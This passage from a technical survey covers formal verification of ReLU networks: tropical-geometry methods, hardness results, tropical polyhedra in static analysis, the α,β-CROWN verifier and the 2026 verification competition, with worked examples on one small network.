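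The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of monomials in g. For a network with one hidden layer, d inputs and k neurons with negative output weights, g has at most C(k, 0) + … + C(k, d) monomials after pruning. With two inputs and twenty neurons, ten of them with negative output weights, this means solving at most 56 programs, while checking every linear region could take 211. The number of programs still grows like k to the power d. It also depends on the chosen pair, so adding max(0, x − y) to both halves of the running example, as in the first section, doubles the number of programs. In a deep network, g can become as unmanageably long as the expanded lists in that section.

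### The certified radius at (1, 1)

In the running example v(1, 1) = 1, so the input (1, 1) is in the positive class, where v exceeds 1/2. We measure distance in the sup norm, the largest change in any coordinate. The inputs within distance r then form a box in which x and y both range from 1 − r to 1 + r. Since g has the monomials 0 and x + y − 1, there are two programs. For r up to 1, they give the following:

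- For the monomial 0, the program minimizes max(x, 0) + max(y, 0). The minimum is 2 − 2r, at the corner (1 − r, 1 − r).
- For the monomial x + y − 1, it minimizes max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) − x − y + 1. This is never below 1, because max(x, 0) ≥ x and max(y, 0) ≥ y, and it equals 1 at (1, 1).

The minimum of v on the box is min(2 − 2r, 1), which is above 1/2 exactly when r < 3/4. At r = 3/4, the corner (1/4, 1/4) lies on the decision boundary, so the certified radius of 3/4 cannot be improved.

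Ordinary methods give these radii for the same input:

| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1/8 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 1/4 |
| Linear relaxation | 3/4 |
| Tropical form | 3/4 |

Interval bounds compute a range for each neuron separately. For r up to 1/2, the outputs of the first two neurons are at least 1 − r, and the output of the third is at most 1 + 2r. This gives v ≥ 2(1 − r) − (1 + 2r) = 1 − 4r, which is above 1/2 only for r < 1/8. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest x and y with the largest x + y, and no input has both.

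The Lipschitz constant is the most the output can change per unit of distance in the input. In the running example it is 2, because v = x + y on the triangle and both coordinates can change at once. An input with v = 1 must therefore move a distance of at least 1/4 before the output can fall to 1/2.

The linear relaxation does better because it preserves the dependence on x and y. For r < 1, the first two neurons are on throughout the box, so they need no relaxation. The third has input z = x + y − 1, which ranges from 1 − 2r to 1 + 2r. For r > 1/2 it is unstable (on for some inputs in the box and off for others), and the relaxation replaces max(z, 0) by the chord that joins its values at the two ends of this range. At the corner (1 − r, 1 − r), z is at the lower end, where the chord is exact, so the relaxed output equals the true value, 2 − 2r. The chord has a slope below 1, so the relaxed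 output grows with x + y and is smallest at this corner. One linear program therefore finds the exact minimum, and the tropical form adds nothing in this example.

The relaxation is not always exact. Consider the claim that v ≤ 1 when x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The first two neurons are now unstable, with chords (x + 1)/2 and (y + 1)/2. At (1/2, 1/2) the relaxed output is 3/4 + 3/4 − 0 = 3/2, so the relaxation cannot prove the claim. For an upper bound, f and g exchange roles. Maximizing m − g for each of the four monomials m of f gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. The largest of these is the maximum of v, so the claim is true.

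A standard verifier would reach the same answer by branch and bound, splitting into four cases, with each of the first two neurons on or off, and solving a linear program for each. The four programs have the same objectives as the tropical ones, but each covers only one quadrant of the box. The same correspondence holds for any network with one hidden layer. To prove a lower bound, the relaxation is already exact for neurons with positive output weights, and listing the monomials of g amounts to splitting every neuron with a negative output weight. The tropical method therefore uses the same kind of case split, but verifiers usually split only as many neurons as they need.

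### The same test over all inputs

If we drop the box, the linear programs become a condition on polytopes, and f ≥ g holds everywhere exactly when every lifted point of g lies in or directly below the lifted polytope of f.

To see why, take a monomial a·x + b of g, with lifted point (a, b). Suppose some point (a, b′) of f's polytope has b′ ≥ b. This point is a weighted average of the lifted points of f, so a·x + b′ is the same weighted average of the monomials of f. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a·x + b ≤ a·x + b′ ≤ f(x) for every x.

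Suppose instead that (a, b) is neither in the polytope nor below it. Then a hyperplane separates (a, b) from the polytope and everything below it. If the hyperplane is not vertical, we can scale its normal vector to the form (x, 1), and a·x + b > f(x) at this input x. If it is vertical, the slope a lies outside the slopes that f's polytope covers, and moving x far enough in the normal direction makes a·x + b larger than f(x).

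In the running example, the lifted points of f are the corners of the unit square at height 0, and those of g are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1). The first point of g is a corner of the square and the second lies directly below a corner, so v ≥ 0 everywhere. To test whether v ≥ c, we raise both points of g by c. For any positive c, the point (0, 0, c) is above the square, so 0 is the best lower bound on v.

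The claim that v ≤ 1 everywhere fails the corresponding test. The lifted polytope of g + 1 is a segment above the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the point (1, 0, 0) of f is not below any part of it. A vertical hyperplane with normal direction (1, −1) separates the point from the segment, and v grows without limit in that direction.

If a network has no biases, all its lifted points have height 0, so "in or below" becomes "in". If it also has only one hidden layer, the polytopes of f and g are zonotopes, Z⁺ and Z⁻, and the network's output is nonnegative everywhere exactly when Z⁻ fits inside Z⁺. Without its bias, the running example is max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) − max(x + y, 0). Z⁺ is the unit square and Z⁻ is its diagonal, so the output is never negative. The square does not fit inside the diagonal, so the output is positive somewhere, such as at (1, −1), where it is 1.

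Testing whether a point lies in a zonotope is easy because it only requires solving a linear program for multipliers between 0 and 1, one for each segment, that produce the point. Testing whether one zonotope contains another means repeating this for every vertex of the inner one, and a zonotope built from n segments in d dimensions can have on the order of n^(d−1) vertices.

### How hard verification is

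An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a given input violates a property, so deciding whether such an input exists is in NP. Deciding whether the property holds for every input is in coNP. If P ≠ NP, as most complexity theorists believe, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem in polynomial time.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof needs only one hidden layer and inputs from the unit cube, but it uses more outputs than inputs. Weng and colleagues (2018) proved hardness for a single output, using networks with arbitrarily many hidden layers.

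That left open the case of one hidden layer and one output, which Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) settled in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They prove that deciding whether such a network is ever positive is NP-complete, even without biases. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph, whose edges have positive or negative integer weights, can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input for each vertex and outputs the sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges, where w is the edge's weight and each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. The output is positive somewhere exactly when some division has positive weight. For example, suppose a graph has three vertices, with weights 2 between vertices 1 and 2, −1 between 1 and 3, and −3 between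 2 and 3. Separating vertex 1 from the others cuts edges of total weight 2 − 1 = 1, and the network's output at (1, 0, 0) is also 1.

Verification with one hidden layer and one output is therefore coNP-hard for any threshold and any fixed set of inputs that contains a ball, however small. The output of a network without biases scales with its input, so if it is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding biases can move the origin to any chosen point, so the problem is hard even for simple input sets. Kulmburg and Althoff had already proved in 2021 that zonotope containment is coNP-hard, which implies the same result for networks without biases.

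The same paper shows that it is easier to decide whether a ReLU layer is injective when the layer has few inputs. A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Deciding this is coNP-complete in general, but for d inputs the algorithm of Froese, Grillo and Skutella takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps, each taking polynomial time. It searches for a cell of inputs on which the active neurons do not determine the input. At each level of the search, it considers switching on at most d + 1 neurons, and the search has at most d levels. With ten inputs this is about 26 billion steps, however many neurons the layer has.

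A problem of this kind is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning it can be solved in time equal to some function of the input dimension d multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. Enumerating linear regions scales much worse because the network's width is raised to the power d. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, that factor is 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰.

### Few inputs do not make containment easy

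Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that under standard assumptions no comparable improvement exists for verification or zonotope containment. Deciding whether one zonotope fails to fit inside another is W[1]-hard in the dimension d, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, with k as the parameter. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. The exponential time hypothesis is the stronger assumption that deciding whether logical formulas with three literals per clause are satisfiable requires exponential time. If it holds, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d, so enumerating vertices is close to the best possible method.

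Their proof encodes a graph whose nodes have k colours, and asks for k mutually connected nodes with one of each colour:

1. The network has one input for each colour, and each node gets a whole-number label. The labels come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 are an example.
2. For each node, three ReLU neurons build a spike of height 1 where its colour's input equals its label. Each spike is only 1/4 wide, so an input can activate at most one of them.
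3. For each edge, three more neurons build a ridge of height 1 where the sum of the two colours' inputs equals the sum of the two labels. Since all these sums differ, each ridge identifies one edge.
4. The output adds everything up. If the graph has the required nodes, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower.

For three colours, the maximum is 6 if the graph contains such a triangle and at most 5 if it does not. After subtracting 5, the network is positive somewhere exactly when the triangle exists. The construction still uses biases, which the zonotope form does not allow. They can be removed by adding one input and multiplying the biases by that input or its absolute value, so the zonotopes have k + 1 dimensions.

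Depth makes the problem harder because extra layers can evaluate logical formulas with more alternations between "and" and "or". With h hidden layers, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs, and researchers believe this difficulty increases with h. If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input, because the first layers can decode many separate choices from the digits of one number. Froese and colleagues also prove that approximating a network's maximum over a polyhedron to within any multiplicative factor is W[h]-hard.

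Their results also cover the easy case of the tropical method, where v is convex. We can then take f = v and g = 0, and one linear program is enough. With one hidden layer, checking whether v is convex takes polynomial time, using the same grouping of neurons that tests for a single linear region. With two or more hidden layers, this check is W[1]-hard or worse.

### What the 2026 results add

Some questions are hard even for convex networks. A convex network f with one hidden layer and no biases is determined by a single zonotope whose vertices are the slopes of f. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of f is therefore the length of the longest vector in the zonotope. In the running example, the zonotope is the unit square and its longest vector is (1, 1), so the constant is √2.

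Whether computing this length is fixed-parameter tractable was an open problem until August 2026, when Das and colleagues proved that it is W[1]-hard. They extended the result to the Lipschitz constant for every p-norm with fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. Independently, Cao and colleagues proved hardness for the equivalent zonotope problem, and an AI pipeline proved the Euclidean case. The constant is easier to compute when input changes are measured in the 1-norm, which takes 2d linear programs, or in the sup norm, which takes 2ᵈ.

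Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved the Euclidean case too, even for whole-number weights with at most nine nonzero entries per neuron. Fixed-parameter algorithms can approximate a convex network's sensitivity to any fixed relative error ε, but unless the W[1] assumption fails, no deterministic algorithm can do so in time f(d) multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε. A convex network's sensitivity can therefore be usefully approximated, unlike the maximum of a general network.

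The subtraction makes approximation harder. Froese and colleagues use a known algorithm that replaces a zonotope of any number of segments with one that has on the order of d·log(d)/ε² segments. With high probability, each zonotope fits inside the other when the other is enlarged by a factor of 1 + ε. This guarantee is much stronger than those of the compression methods in the previous section, and it is enough to estimate the longest vector. But if f = 100 and g = 99 at some input, a one percent error in each is enough to change the sign of f − g.

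*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomized algorithm that tests containment approximately. It samples points of the inner zonotope Z⁻ and checks whether they lie in the outer shape. It either finds a point outside, which gives a counterexample for the network, or reports that Z⁻ would fit after shrinking by a factor proportional to √(d/log d), where d is the number of inputs. The report is wrong only with a small probability that the user can choose. Apart from constants, no polynomial-time algorithm that relies only on membership tests for the outer shape achieves a better factor. For 784 inputs, √(d/log d) is about 11. Because Z⁻ may fit only after shrinking, the algorithm can certify only networks whose positive part dominates by a wide margin.

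### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

The hardness results rule out any method, including one based on polytopes, that is exact and fast on every network. Writing a network with one hidden layer as two zonotopes takes almost no time, so all the difficulty of verification lies in the containment test.

These results don't show how hard a particular trained network is to verify. In the graph-cutting proof, every neuron switches along a hyperplane through a single point, and the input set surrounds that point, so even the smallest ball meets every linear region. In the colour proof, thousands of neurons can form narrow spikes at exact whole-number positions. There is no evident reason training would produce either arrangement. A small enough box around a typical input crosses no hyperplane, so the network is affine there. As the box grows, the difficulty depends on how many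 neurons become unstable and how strongly they interact. With u unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵘ cases, however many neurons the network has.

Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Trying all 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) activation patterns would be impossible, but their search could ignore many of the neurons. These results are consistent with the theorems, but they do not guarantee that the next network will be equally easy to verify.

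Hardness also does not rule out fast methods that sometimes give no answer. Interval bounds and linear relaxations take polynomial time and never certify a false property, if rounding errors are handled correctly. If P ≠ NP, every such method must leave some true properties unproved. Only experiments can show how often this happens on the networks people want to verify.

### The algebraic counterpart for polynomial networks

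If the activation is a power such as z² instead of a ReLU, the network computes an ordinary polynomial, and algebraic geometry replaces tropical geometry. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) treats verification as finding the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

For each rival class, they look for the nearest point where its score ties with the score of the predicted class. They prove that there is no need to check whether a third class scores higher at that point. If one did, the predicted class would already have lost its lead somewhere on the straight path from the input to that point, so a closer tie would exist. The argument needs only a continuous classifier with a unique predicted class at the input, so it also applies to ReLU networks.

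The nearest point is a critical point of the distance, so it satisfies a system of polynomial equations. The algorithm starts from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into the required one while tracking every solution, and then keeps the closest real solution. The number of complex critical points for a typical input is called the Euclidean distance degree, and it has been proposed as a measure of how hard verification is. A circle has degree 2, because the only critical points are the nearest and farthest points, while a typical ellipse has degree 4.

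For the running example, the corresponding calculation uses the three flat pieces of the decision boundary. The boundary point nearest to (1, 1) is (1/4, 1/4), at a Euclidean distance of about 1.06. The tropical method gives the same radius if a Euclidean ball replaces the box, although the programs are then still convex but no longer linear.

Both approaches are exact, and both can take exponential time. For the algebraic method, the general upper bound on the number of solutions to follow grows exponentially with the number of variables. Its measure of difficulty, the Euclidean distance degree, depends only on the decision boundary, so two polynomial networks with the same boundary have the same degree. The tropical measure, the number of monomials in g, depends on the chosen pair. Alexandr and colleagues study which weights make the Euclidean distance degree drop. In their experiments,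 simplified attention layers had boundaries with a smaller Euclidean distance degree than typical cubic surfaces in the same number of dimensions, so an architecture can make exact verification easier than the degree of its polynomials suggests.

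## Verifying small networks with tropical polyhedra, compared with standard verifiers

Exact verification can take exponential time, so many verifiers instead compute an enclosure, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, builds the enclosure one layer at a time. It starts with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains all the permitted inputs. For each affine map and each activation, it then finds a shape of the same kind that contains everything this step can produce from the previous shape. If every point of the final shape satisfies the property, the network does too. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the points that violate the property. The interval bounds in the previous section are an example that uses boxes.

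The choice of shape affects both the running time and the amount of excess. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (Goubault, Palumby and colleagues, 2021) uses tropical polyhedra, which fit the ReLU exactly.

### Why the shape fits a ReLU

A tropical polyhedron is the set of solutions to finitely many inequalities whose two sides are maxima, such as max(x, y − 1) ≤ max(y + 2, 0). A bounded tropical polyhedron, like an ordinary one, can also be described by its extreme points, as the set of all their tropical combinations. To form a tropical combination, we choose a number for each point, add it to all of that point's coordinates, and take the maximum in each coordinate. The numbers must be zero or negative, and at least one must be zero. The tropical combinations of two points form a tropical segment.

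Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. The tropical segment between (l, 0) and (u, u) is then exactly the graph of max(z, 0) over that range, including the bend. Each point on the segment is the coordinatewise maximum of the two endpoints after one of them is shifted by a constant that is zero or negative. Adding t − u to both coordinates of (u, u), with t ≤ u, gives (max(l, t), max(0, t)). As t rises from l to u, this point moves along the horizontal axis to the origin and then up the diagonal to (u, u). Smaller values of t give only (l, 0), and shifting (l, 0) instead gives only (u, u).

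An ordinary convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u must also contain the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle includes the point (0, 1/2), even though ReLU(0) = 0.

To apply a whole layer of ReLUs, the analysis replaces each negative coordinate of each extreme point with zero. The new points generate exactly the image of the old polyhedron. The number of extreme points doesn't grow, unlike the number of cases in neuron splitting.

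### What affine layers cost

Ordinary addition is tropical multiplication, so an affine layer is not linear in tropical arithmetic and generally does not map a tropical polyhedron to another tropical polyhedron. Goubault and colleagues therefore enclose the graph of each affine layer in a zone, a set that bounds each variable and the difference between any two variables. They give formulas for the smallest zone that does this, which for m inputs and n outputs is a tropical polyhedron with at most m + n + 1 extreme points.

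A zone can match a line exactly only if the line's slope is 0 or 1. For y = x/2 with x between −1 and 1, the smallest zone containing this segment requires both y and y − x to lie between −1/2 and 1/2. At x = 0 it allows any y from −1/2 to 1/2, although the true value is 0. If the slope is negative, the zone is the full rectangle, so it keeps no relation between x and y.

Sums of neurons are a more serious problem. In the running example, suppose x and y range from −1 to 1 and we again want to prove that v ≤ 1. The inputs to the three ReLUs are x, y and x + y − 1. At the corner (1, −1) they are (1, −1, −1), and at (−1, 1) they are (−1, 1, −1). Any tropical polyhedron that contains both points also contains their coordinatewise maximum, (1, 1, −1). No input produces this combination, because x = y = 1 makes the third value 1. After the ReLUs, the point becomes (1, 1, 0), which gives v = 2.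 The analysis can therefore prove only v ≤ 2, the same bound as interval arithmetic, and a tighter tropical polyhedron than the zone would not help.

### How the authors limit the loss

One remedy is octagons, which also bound the sum of any two variables. Goubault and colleagues represent them by adding a second variable for the negative of each neuron, which doubles the number of dimensions. Octagons still relate only two neurons at a time. The point (1, 1, −1) satisfies every octagon constraint in the running example, so the bound remains 2.

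Another remedy is to subdivide the inputs. For an affine function of one variable on N subintervals, the combined polyhedron has at most N + 2 extreme points. With several variables there is no such formula, so Goubault and colleagues add a list of valid inequalities that tightens the enclosure without making it optimal. They illustrate this on a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and two outputs:

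y₁ = max(x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0) and y₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 0).

The first enclosure of the pairs (y₁, y₂) has 2.5 times the area of the true range. Splitting the range of x₁ at 0 reduces the factor to 1.5, and a further subdivision reduces it to 1.25.

Subdivision is slow on the running example. If we analyse squares of side s separately, the square that touches (1, 1) contains the corners (1, 1 − s) and (1 − s, 1), whose tropical combination gives v = 1 + s. Proving v ≤ 1.1 therefore takes a grid of 400 squares, and no finite grid proves v ≤ 1. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

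To analyse each new layer of a deep network, the method first encloses the previous layer's values in a box, which discards the relations between neurons. It then recovers some of these relations by intersecting the result with the earlier polyhedron. Goubault and colleagues extend their two-output network with a neuron whose input is u₂ = y₁ − y₂ + 1. The box allows y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so analysing this layer alone gives u₂ − y₂ ≤ 2. The first layer's polyhedron also requires y₁ ≤ y₂, and the intersection lowers the bound to 1.

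A tropical polyhedron can be described by inequalities, which make it easy to intersect with another, or by extreme points, which make it easy to eliminate the variables of inner layers. Doing both requires converting between the two descriptions, which takes a lot of computation.

### Sizes, times and precision

Goubault and colleagues built one prototype that uses only extreme points and one that converts between both descriptions. The neuron counts below include inputs and outputs.

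| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Extreme points only | Both descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-output example | 2 | 4 | 0.006 s | 1.83 s |
| Quadcopter controller | 18 | 69 | 0.2 s | 470 s |
| TORA controller | 4 | 105 | 0.75 s | 815 s |
| Two car controllers | 4 | 506 | 89 s and 105 s | no result |
| Network with five hidden layers | 2 | 59 | 0.2 s | 1,682 s |

The times in the last row are for different analyses, because the version with only extreme points skips the intersections between layers. The slower prototype also runs interpreted code with exact fractions, so part of the gap comes from the software. On random networks with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the fast prototype took about 35 seconds, including six for the polyhedra. Its running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

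The precision varies even on small networks. One test network has 13 neurons and eight outputs. The true range is 0 to 2 for seven of the outputs, and the other is always 0. The analysis found the exact range for four outputs, but gave upper bounds of 4 for three and 6 for one. On a four-neuron example from earlier work on verification, it found the correct range of each output and useful relations between inputs and outputs, but missed that the two outputs add up to at most 2. A method that relaxes the ReLUs one at a time finds this bound because it can describe sums.

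The method is more precise when the property compares outputs. In the two-output network, the zone proves that y₂ is never smaller than y₁ because this property is a bound on the difference y₂ − y₁. Zones therefore suit classification well, because it depends on which score is largest.

Goubault and colleagues also use this network to argue that convex sets are too coarse. They consider the property that y₁ ≤ 0.5 whenever x₁ lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Over the full input box, y₁ is 0 for negative x₁ and ranges from 0 to x₁ for positive x₁. A tropical polyhedron matches this set exactly, but its ordinary convex hull reaches y₁ = 0.625 at x₁ = 0.25, so a single convex enclosure computed over the full box cannot prove the property. A standard verifier would start from the smaller box, where interval arithmetic proves the property by giving y₁ ≤ 0.25 + 1 − 1 = 0.25. The prototype cannot prove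 it from the full box either, because it replaces the tropical polyhedron with the smallest zone around it and solves a linear program. Minimizing over the polyhedron itself is not a convex problem, and Goubault and colleagues leave that to future work.

They do not time their method against any other verifier. They describe the aircraft collision avoidance networks verified by Katz and colleagues as a typical application, but do not test their method on them.

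### Later work on exact shapes

The paper by Goubault and colleagues has seven citations in the University of Colorado's publication database, and no later tool appears to have developed tropical polyhedra for larger networks. The closest recent work is *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), which represents a network as maxima and sums of piecewise-linear functions without expanding them. Their method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the network's function and splits the input space only where a query requires it. It stops with a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of budget, the answer "unknown". The pieces are ordinary polyhedra and the search is branch and bound, so the max-plus algebra mainly provides notation. They tested a minimal prototype on small feedforward, convolutional and graph networks.

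Like tropical polyhedra, hybrid zonotopes can match the ReLU graph exactly, as *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) explains. A hybrid zonotope is a sum of segments in which some multipliers can only be −1 or 1, so it can describe a union of separate pieces. It also handles affine maps exactly, and its description of a ReLU network grows only linearly. The difficulty is that a solver still has to search over the values of the two-valued multipliers. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) therefore keeps the exact graph for a chosen number of unstable neurons and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest.

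### How standard verifiers work

Ordinary zonotopes have the opposite strengths to tropical polyhedra. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope, in the form verifiers use, as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. The image of a zonotope under an affine map is exactly another zonotope, but an unstable ReLU has to be over-approximated, usually by enclosing its graph in a parallelogram, which adds one generator. In the running example, this gives the bound v ≤ 7/4.

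Linear bound propagation is the core of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition. For an unstable neuron with input z, the upper bound is the chord from the previous section. The lower bound can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. The third neuron of the running example enters with a minus sign, so an upper bound on v needs a lower bound on that neuron:

v ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (y + 1)/2 − α(x + y − 1).

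The largest value of the right-hand side over the box is 2 for α = 0 and 3 for α = 1. For α = 1/2, the terms in x and y cancel and the bound is 3/2, which matches the linear program's bound. α,β-CROWN chooses these slopes for all unstable neurons at once by gradient ascent. Every choice gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any time.

If the bound is still too weak, the verifier splits neurons. For the claim v ≤ 1, three cases are enough:

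- If the neuron max(x, 0) is off, then v ≤ (y + 1)/2 ≤ 1, with α = 0.
- If max(x, 0) is on and max(y, 0) is off, then v ≤ x ≤ 1, again with α = 0.
- If both are on, then α = 1 gives v ≤ x + y − (x + y − 1) = 1.

Each case also restricts the inputs, and the β in the tool's name refers to the multipliers that use this restriction. Suppose we want a lower bound on v when the first two neurons are on. The chord for the third neuron gives v ≥ 3(x + y)/4 − 1/2, which falls to −2 at the corner (−1, −1). But x and y must be nonnegative in this case, which excludes that corner, so we can subtract βx and βy from the bound for any β ≥ 0 and it remains valid. With β = 3/4, its minimum rises from −2 to −1/2. Splitting the third neuron as well gives v ≥ 0.

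The table collects the upper bounds on v for the whole box:

| Method | Proved upper bound on v |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 |
| Tropical polyhedron, without subdivision | 2 |
| Zonotope | 7/4 |
| Linear bounds with optimized slopes | 3/2 |
| Linear bounds with three cases | 1 (exact) |

These bounds need only matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly for many cases at once. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation) and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Splitting neurons can't remove the remaining error of tropical polyhedra in the same way, because that error comes from the affine layers.

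### Results of the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report results for thirteen tools in the 2026 neural network verification competition, and none of the tool descriptions mentions a tropical method. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

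α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, solved 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551, or 46 percent.

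The overall share is flattering, because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark with very small networks. The results differ widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | One hidden layer | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
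| CIFAR-100 images | Residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | Residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| ImageNet images | VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 images | Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change, so few of the network's neurons are likely to be unstable. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but they multiply neuron values together, and linear bounds on products are loose. The benchmark's designers also removed the instances that a basic linear method could prove.

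Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result needs caution because the designers had also removed instances with known counterexamples, which makes a false proof hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but tools do not yet have to provide machine-checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

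One benchmark comes close to directly testing tropical structure. It uses two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minima of affine functions, and its proposer wanted to compare specialized algorithms that exploit this form with general-purpose verifiers. α,β-CROWN and three other general verifiers solved all 32 instances, on networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Four tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes logical formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, so the hardness described in the previous section does not yet appear at this size.

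### What the two approaches share

Both approaches rely on activation patterns, but their use in verification did not come from tropical geometry. Katz and colleagues split verification problems into cases by neuron state in 2017, a year before the first papers on the tropical form of ReLU networks.

At least five of the 2026 tools use zonotopes, but these contain the values neurons can take on a given set of inputs, not the slopes and constant terms of a polynomial. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces their use to Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and names Gehr and colleagues (2018) as the first to apply them to neural networks.

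Verifiers took neuron splitting, the counterpart of listing the monomials of g, from constraint solving and optimization. Verification and tropical geometry share a good deal of mathematics, but there is no sign that leading verifiers have taken an algorithm from tropical geometry.

### What is proved about large models

Most proofs about image classifiers cover a small box around each test image. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks classifies 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 percent keep the correct label when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Across six such networks, 5 percent of the 60,000 verification tasks remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.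 Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe the accuracy gap between provably safe and ordinary networks as wide and poorly understood, and ask whether convex relaxations are fundamentally responsible. Non-convex shapes such as tropical polyhedra could in principle avoid any such limit, but nobody has tested them at this scale.

In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a separate, much smaller network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the vector. The verifier proves that the small network gives the same answer throughout a box that contains the vectors of a sentence's paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so it doesn't guarantee that a new paraphrase's vector falls inside the box.

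Researchers have begun to prove statements about parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention sets how much each position in a text draws on the others. The method uses a generalization of zonotopes and takes about one second per text sample for the first layer. One set of results covers 480 queries, from five samples, twelve attention heads and eight positions. Each certificate holds for small changes around one input and concerns a single layer, so it guarantees nothing about the whole model's output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies ordinary zonotopes to language models with the CORA tool. The method never certifies a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one.

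A proof about every prompt is much further away. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Global limits on how fast the output can change do not solve this, because they become looser with every layer and prevent the sharp attention that many tasks need. The paper concludes that practical verification has to restrict the prompts to a set with a compact symbolic description, such as a regular language.

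## Building classifiers with tropical layers to resist adversarial inputs

The verifiers in the previous section try to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the class a trained network assigns to it. A designer can instead choose layers that limit how far a small change can move the output. Several groups have built such layers using a distance from tropical geometry.

### The tropical distance and the layer built on it

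The tropical distance between two vectors x and w is the range of their coordinate differences:

d(x, w) = max(xᵢ − wᵢ) − min(xᵢ − wᵢ).

For x = (1, 3, 0) and w = (1, 1, 1) the differences are 0, 2 and −1, so the distance is 2 − (−1) = 3. Adding the same number to every coordinate of x shifts all the differences equally and leaves the distance unchanged. This shift is multiplication by a constant in tropical arithmetic, so the distance compares vectors up to tropical scaling.

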